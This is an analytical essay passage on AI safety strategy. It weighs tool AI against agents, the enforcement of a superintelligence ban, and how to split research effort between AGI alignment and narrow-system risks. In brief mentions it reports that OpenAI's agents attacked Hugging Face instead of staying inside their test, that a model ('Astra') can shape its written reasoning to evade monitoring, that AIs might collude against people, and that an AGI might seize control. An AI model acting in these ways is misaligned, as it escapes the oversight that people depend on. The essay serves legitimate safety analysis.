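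Scientist AI would be general, although people sometimes group it with narrow AI. Judging whether an action is harmful might require knowledge of chemistry, law and human psychology. Bengio wants to remove agency and keep breadth, while von Wendt wants to limit breadth. This distinction matters in practice because the tool AI proposal could allow a large Scientist AI as a passive system, but the draft agreement would probably ban it.

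The main weakness is that someone could give the system agency. A simple program could repeatedly query the system for the action that would best achieve a goal, then carry it out. Aguirre recognises that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that have little ability to plan, or that avoid answering questions about what to do. These limits would help only while nobody could remove them, so they are unreliable for a model that anyone can download.

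### Whether agents would outcompete tools

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools would lose out to agents. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets AI act directly will be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't. He also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data, experiments and lines of thought learns more than one that receives whatever its developers supply. Companies would therefore have reason to turn their tools into agents even if everyone agreed that tools were safer.

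Events since then have mostly supported him. The leading companies now sell general-purpose agents, and Anthropic describes human review as a bottleneck in its own programming. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) finds the same pressure in police work. To check an AI-written summary of evidence properly, an officer has to repeat the analysis, so the software saves time only if the officer checks less.

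Drexler replies that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. A company that makes a million routine decisions a day can't have someone approve each one, but its board can spend a week on a decision that will shape the next ten years. This argument is convincing for large decisions that people can recognise in advance, but less so for software agents, which can do serious damage through a long series of small actions.

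Aguirre would change the incentives by law. If a company had to pay for any harm its agent caused, a slower tool might be more profitable. Gwern's argument is therefore weaker against a rule that binds every competitor than against voluntary restraint, although a country outside the rule would still gain an advantage from agents.

### Whether a safe system could stop the others

Even if a careful developer builds only safe, limited AI, someone else may still build a dangerous AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls an action that prevents anyone from doing so a "pivotal act". In 2022 he argued that no AI weak enough to be safe without solving alignment would be strong enough to perform one. To illustrate roughly how powerful the AI would need to be, he imagined one that destroys every advanced AI chip in the world. Such an AI would have to design new technology and deploy it against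 resistance, and he would not trust an unaligned system with those abilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act, meaning one that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His evidence was mainly that nobody had been able to name such an act, which is a reason for doubt but not a proof. His argument also applies to a single system that solves the whole problem. Narrow tools could instead make an agreement between governments easier to reach and enforce, for example by helping inspectors detect hidden data centres or check what a chip has been used for. None of these tools would be pivotal by itself, because governments would still have to decide to act on what the tools found.

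MIRI's own researchers wrote the draft agreement, so someone can doubt that a weak AI can stop AGI and still think that governments can. But Scher and colleagues don't think better defences alone would be enough. They think AI will probably lead to at least one technology, possibly in biology, that is cheap to attack with and too hard to defend against.

### Keeping a ban in place for decades

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and better algorithms could undermine it well before then. They estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft allows clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to stay outside monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster takes about a week to do 10²² calculations, so it would take about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. After four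 years of improvement at the estimated rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about nine days.

That is why the draft restricts research as well as computing. If the restrictions slowed progress to 30% a year, reaching the same point would take about 17 years instead of four, ignoring any improvement in chips. Even an imperfect ban could cause a long delay, but progress comes unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of seven. A new approach that needed far less computing could make the limits useless with little warning.

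Advocates of building narrow systems instead of AGI have some good answers on enforcement. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and perhaps tens of thousands of people at most have the skills for the restricted research. International inspectors already monitor nuclear plants around the clock. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty could still be useful after those failures, while a single violation might defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

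Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They accept that their proposed agreement lacks enough political support and that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They consider the present course more dangerous because it could leave a few people in control of a superintelligence. They would lift the ban only after alignment researchers had built up years of successful results, so alignment research would have to continue during the ban.

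Aguirre also expects computing limits to become harder to maintain, but he thinks the harm from waiting is small compared with the risk, because humanity could still build AGI later. He acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer, which would be a serious loss for people who need them now. How much delay is justified despite that loss depends on how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe, and supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about that.

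### Writing "narrow" into a rule

Any rule that favours narrow AI has to define "narrow", and the trouble over ESM3 in the EU AI Act shows that this is difficult even for a protein model. The draft agreement would judge research by whether it advances general cognitive capabilities. AlphaEvolve would be hard to classify under this test, because its task was to speed up calculations, one of which helped train Gemini. A committee would have to decide such cases, and companies would look for ways around its decisions.

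Relins and Birks offer a clearer rule for public services: "follow the model, not the wrapper". If a police force buys a program that only sorts emergency calls, they would treat it as general-purpose AI if it runs on a general-purpose language model. They would also treat a longer process as general-purpose AI if a general-purpose model performed any one step in it. Drexler came to see general models in focused roles as a natural way to provide services, but most of those services would not be narrow under Relins and Birks's rule.

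The rule is easy to apply but may cover too much, since a reliable check on the output can matter more than the kind of model that produced it. The rule would classify AlphaProof as general-purpose because Gemini suggested candidate answers at the 2024 Olympiad, even though Lean checked every step of the final proofs.

Relins and Birks recommend that police prefer a narrow tool wherever one is viable, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Developers of a narrow tool have to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. A police force can then measure how often a face-matching system is wrong, compare its error rates across ethnic groups, and say who is responsible for acting on a match. A long written analysis has no such standard, and it can mislead through emphasis or omission even when every sentence is true.

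Their paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and it slightly overstates the contrast. A police force can also test a general-purpose model on labelled examples if the model only sorts calls into five categories, although it would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. A testable tool can still be unfair. Relins and Birks cite the poor record of some narrow systems in criminal justice, including facial recognition.

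They expect that a narrow tool often won't be viable, because the data doesn't exist or development would cost too much. In those cases, they want a police force to record why it needs a general-purpose model. They would also pause the use of these models in police operations until researchers have developed ways to test them for particular police tasks.

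## How much effort AGI alignment should get

Even MIRI's researchers, who want governments to ban superintelligence for decades, would continue alignment research during the ban. No such ban exists, so funders and researchers still have to decide how to divide their effort between alignment and narrow systems. The best division depends on how much harm one more researcher would prevent in each field.

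### Equal harm, different priorities

Take a unit of work to be one researcher for one year. Let L_A be the expected loss from AGI, meaning the probability of each possible catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be, added up. Let L_N be the expected loss from narrow systems. A unit of alignment work reduces L_A by a fraction a and L_N by a fraction b. A unit of work on narrow systems reduces L_N by a fraction c and L_A by a fraction d. The harm that each unit prevents is then:

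alignment work: aL_A + bL_N

narrow-system work: dL_A + cL_N

Alignment work is better when

(a − d)L_A > (c − b)L_N

The table gives two examples with invented numbers, in thousandths. In both, L_A and L_N are equal and set to 1.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| a: alignment work reduces AGI risk | 3 | 1 |
| b: alignment work reduces narrow-system risk | 1 | 0 |
| c: narrow-system work reduces narrow-system risk | 2 | 2 |
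| d: narrow-system work reduces AGI risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total harm prevented by alignment work | 4 | 1 |
| Total harm prevented by narrow-system work | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Narrow systems and AGI are equally dangerous in both examples, but alignment work is the better choice in the first and narrow-system work is the better choice in the second. In the first example, alignment work remains the better choice unless the loss from narrow systems is more than 2.5 times the loss from AGI. In the second, narrow-system work remains the better choice unless the loss from AGI is more than four times the loss from narrow systems.

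Premise 1 of the argument for moving effort away from alignment is about the size of L_N, and premise 3 amounts to the claim that b is close to zero. The argument leaves out a and d. Nobody has measured any of the four fractions, and it may be impossible to measure a before AGI exists, but there is some evidence about the others.

### What each kind of work does for the other

Alignment work already helps with general-purpose agents, but it does little to reduce the risks from submarine detectors or protein models. So b is well above zero if the nearer risks include those from general-purpose agents, and close to zero if they come only from specialised tools. Much of the disagreement about premise 3 is about which systems to count.

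A few alignment methods might also help with specialised tools, though this has not been established. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned. Biological models are neural networks too, so the same techniques might show whether one has regained a dangerous ability after its developers removed viral data from its training. Methods for learning what people value could improve a feed that ranks posts by engagement, if the company wanted that.

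A method can also help with today's systems but be of little use for AGI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that techniques which fail on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning might be one such technique. It catches misbehaviour now, but Astra has more control over what it writes than its predecessor did. A funder who judged this method by its success with current agents would overestimate its usefulness for AGI.

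Work on narrow systems can also reduce AGI risk, so d is not zero. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) said that people could use AI to make biological weapons, and it also treated increasingly capable AI systems as a source of risk themselves. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop an attacker of either kind, human or AI, and better computer security could also help against both.

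### People and money

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from around 300 in 2022, and roughly 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These rough figures cover organisations known for such work, so they miss many academics, and they include people who study misuse. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people making sure AI is safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

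Money has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals for the largest philanthropic funder in the field:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

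One $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was about as large as all of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants combined that year up to September.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. That total is too high because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. Many of the entries are also guesses. The total includes money for work other than AGI alignment. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million, covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of the models themselves. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, focuses partly on misuse. This mix makes it hard to check a claim that alignment already gets too much.

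Extra money also does less good as a field grows. A common assumption is that each doubling of spending buys the same reduction in risk, which makes the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to current spending. If AI safety and biosecurity were equally valuable at equal funding, Coefficient Giving's figures would make the next biosecurity dollar nearly seven times as useful. But governments also fund this work. The Pandemic Fund (2026), an international fund for pandemic preparedness, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in one round in February. Adding that sum to biosecurity spending reduces the ratio to about 1.5. That is probably too low, since much of the fund's work is not aimed at engineered pathogens. Neither ratio includes what AI companies spend on safety.

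Under the same assumption, if the table describes the next unit of work when both fields have equal resources, the best way to split a budget is in proportion to the totals. Alignment should then get 62% of the budget (4/6.5) in the first example and 29% (1/3.5) in the second. So even someone who is confident that the second example is right should not defund alignment.

Money may soon be less scarce than people who can use it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The article points out that a fall in AI share prices would then cut the budget for independent scrutiny of AI.

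*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in their first year. Recruiters have reason to stress a job's importance, but the organisation's September update also names staff time as its main constraint. So Premise 4, that resources are limited, seems truer of skilled people than of money. People are also harder to move between fields. A donor can switch from interpretability to DNA screening in an afternoon, while an interpretability researcher would need years to become as useful there as a trained biologist.

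### The case for nearer systems

People who prefer to work on existing systems often argue that those systems' problems are better understood. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. He has a point about a, the effect of alignment work on AGI risk. Someone who builds a better screening system for DNA orders can test it on known dangerous sequences next month and change it if it fails. But alignment researchers have to study today's models and hope that the results apply to AGI.

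But uncertainty about a doesn't make it small. If alignment work had a 50% chance of reducing AGI risk by 6 thousandths and a 50% chance of achieving nothing, its expected effect would be 3 thousandths, the same as in the first example. A funder who cares about expected harm should treat the two cases alike. Quick feedback is still valuable because it helps researchers abandon useless projects sooner.

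Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the usual division into near-term and long-term problems combines four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI or much more advanced AI
- whether to study immediate effects on society or effects far in the future
- whether to prefer problems that are well understood or accept speculative ones
- whether to consider harms of every size or concentrate on extreme ones

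Each is a matter of degree, and people can combine them in any way. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an argument that went wrong because people ignored this. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey of experts to show that it was not coming soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case didn't depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance, which in the terms used here is a disagreement about L_A and a.

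They also point to the neglected long-term effects of existing AI. Examples would include surveillance that helps a regime stay in power for generations and a lasting change in what people expect to keep private. Someone who sorts problems into "current harms" and "future AGI" could easily miss both. This is a good reason to give some narrow systems more attention than they get, but it doesn't show that the attention should be taken away from AGI alignment.

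### Failures that nobody can reverse

The main reason for keeping AGI alignment the top priority is that people might never recover from a failure. After a bad cyberattack, a company can restore its systems and improve its security. If an AGI permanently took control, nobody would have another chance to apply the lessons, and the loss would include everything that later generations might have done. On this view, L_A could be many times larger than L_N.

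If L_A were 100 times as large, even the second example would favour alignment, which would prevent 100 units of harm compared with 52 for narrow-system work. Not everyone would accept the factor of 100, which depends on how likely an AGI catastrophe is and how much weight one gives to people who don't exist yet. It also depends on how many narrow systems could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe, since a pandemic or nuclear war that ended civilisation would count as much as a hostile AGI.

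People who put alignment first need to argue that it reduces AGI risk more than the alternatives do, as well as that the risk is large. If alignment work and narrow-system work both reduced AGI risk by 0.5 thousandths, the AGI terms would cancel out, and the second example would favour narrow-system work however large L_A is.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, doubts that alignment as researchers usually practise it is enough. It mostly concerns one AI system that serves one person or institution, whereas he expects the danger to come from many systems that serve many people with different aims. Each system could do what its owner wants while together they damage everyone's prospects, as in an arms race. He considers alignment a useful first step towards existential safety, his term for preventing AI from posing risks as serious as human extinction, but thinks it is a mistake to treat the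 two as the same.

### Ranking research by its bearing on survival

Critch and Krueger use the concept of "prepotence" instead of contrasting narrow AI with AGI. According to Critch's web page for *ARCHES*, AI is prepotent if it transforms the whole world and people can't turn it off, or could do so only with great difficulty, even if they worked together. A system could be prepotent without matching people at most tasks. For example, an automated network that ran much of the world's trade might qualify if nobody could do without it. Prepotence is a more useful test than generality for deciding what to work on, because it directly concerns whether people could still correct a mistake.

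*ARCHES* examines 29 research directions and deliberately doesn't rank them. In a later post, Critch, writing alone, gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 and called the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows seven of those areas.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
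| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences into one decision) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Fairness, usually considered a near-term concern, scores far above preference learning, which is central to aligning a model with its user. Robustness scores low partly because companies will fund it anyway, since they need it to sell products. A funder who followed this reasoning would ask whether anyone else was about to do the work, regardless of the kind of system involved.

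The scores are one person's opinion from around 2020, before chatbots became widespread, and should not determine a budget. Commercial pressure has not eliminated alignment failures. OpenAI had good reason to want its agents to stay inside their test, but the agents attacked Hugging Face anyway.

Critch and Krueger also discuss how each of their 29 directions could do harm, so a or c could be negative. For example, Critch says that research that teaches AI systems to cooperate might prevent destructive conflicts between them, but might also help them collude against people.

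### Work that serves both aims

In a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities, one concerned with immediate problems and the other with distant ones, and argued for connecting them. Critch and Krueger cite that paper to support the related point that most research relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics.

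A project that reduces AGI risk and narrow-system risk by 2 thousandths each would prevent 4 units of harm if the losses are equal. It ties with alignment work in the first example and beats both options in the second, so a funder who can't tell which example is closer to the truth should choose it. Such projects might include monitoring and securing AI agents or reducing military rivalry over AI. Ngo's four questions about narrow AI also lead to work of this kind.

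Specialised alignment work can prevent more harm than a shared project. If the loss from AGI were ten times the loss from narrow systems, the alignment work in the first example would prevent 31 units of harm, while the shared project would prevent 22. People who are confident that AGI is the much larger danger are right to keep funding specialised research, including theory that has no use today.

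Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes using AI to reduce several risks at once. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up three groups of applications. Epistemic tools would help people understand a fast-moving situation and avoid catastrophic decisions. Coordination tools would help rivals reach agreements, for example through automated negotiation between AI companies or countries that would all prefer not to race. The third group would address specific dangers.

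Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) conclude from this, in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, that people who work on existential risk should put more effort into such applications, plan for a world in which thinking is abundant, and prepare to help automate the work. Their case depends on timing. A negotiation tool that arrives after an arms race has led to war is too late to prevent that war, so building it a year earlier could matter a great deal, even if someone would eventually have built it anyway.

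Only work that companies would not have done anyway counts as a gain. Businesses already want good research assistants, but they have less reason to build a tool for verifying a treaty. This strategy also makes alignment research more valuable, because many of these tools would run on general-purpose models, and a government that relies on an AI adviser in a crisis needs to know that the adviser is not misleading it. A tool that helps people coordinate may also help a group seize power.

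### What has to start early

Critch thinks the most valuable thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety is to anticipate what governments will want to require of AI in 10 to 30 years, and show that it can be done. Lawmakers are reluctant to demand something that looks technically impossible. Companies can call a rule unreasonable, and may be right, if the method needed to comply is ten years of research away, but that objection is much harder to make once a working method exists.

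Before a government could require companies to prove that their agents stay within their permissions, researchers would need to develop a reliable test. That would take years, so funding that arrived in the year of the vote could pay for lobbying but would come too late for the research. Similarly, for narrow systems, regulators could more easily demand safeguards for biological models if developers had already shown that the safeguards worked.

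Organisations also need time to hire and train people, which Coefficient Giving says makes money now worth more to them than money in two years. This claim supports early spending on both alignment and biosecurity, so it doesn't favour either.

Even people who would leave most alignment research to future AI have reason to fund research now on how to judge whether that AI's work is sound.

### How the date of AGI changes the answer

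Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) in 2047. The definition of AGI was demanding, since the AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

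In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. At that pace, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after seven doublings, in late 2028. This is an extrapolation, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Being able to complete long software tasks is also not the same as being AGI.

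To see how much the date of AGI's arrival matters, suppose narrow systems cause an expected loss of 1 unit a year until AGI arrives, and AGI then causes an expected loss of 20 units. The table applies the fractions from the two examples to these losses, with results in thousandths of a unit.

| | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from narrow systems before AGI | 3 units | 24 units |
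| First example: alignment work prevents | 63 | 84 |
| First example: narrow-system work prevents | 16 | 58 |
| Second example: alignment work prevents | 20 | 20 |
| Second example: narrow-system work prevents | 16 | 58 |

In the first example, alignment work is the better choice no matter when AGI arrives. In the second, it is slightly better if AGI is 3 years away and much worse if AGI is 24 years away. So people who disagree only about when AGI will arrive can reasonably choose different work.

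The calculation is too simple in two ways. The danger from narrow systems wouldn't end when AGI arrived, so the short-timeline column is too favourable to alignment. The fractions would change with the date. If AGI is 3 years away, a theory that needs 10 years to develop will come too late, and monitoring that companies can install next year becomes more valuable. If AGI is 24 years away, there is time to develop the theory and train people to apply it.

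Coefficient Giving hedges by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while the others cover a range of dates. Its staff expect most of their projects to be worthwhile even if AGI takes much longer. Another reason to put some weight on early dates is that people who prepare for 2029 and turn out to be wrong will still have time to change course. This argument has limits, since an engineered pandemic could also happen before 2029.

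### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think attention to AGI is itself harmful. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and, for the second experiment, also in Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated each kind of risk.

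Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

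This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, and that hearing about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs, raises people's concern more. Someone who wants public support for AI regulation may therefore do better to talk about nearer harms, even if AGI is their main reason for wanting regulation.

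Attitudes also can't show where money goes. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying any less about bias, but funders have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time. To find out whether concern about AGI takes resources from other problems, researchers would have to compare the budgets and agendas of similar institutions before and after they took up AGI. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety and its spending on biosecurity each rose at least fivefold between 2024 and 2026. But its total giving grew too, and nobody knows how much biosecurity would have received if AI safety had received less.
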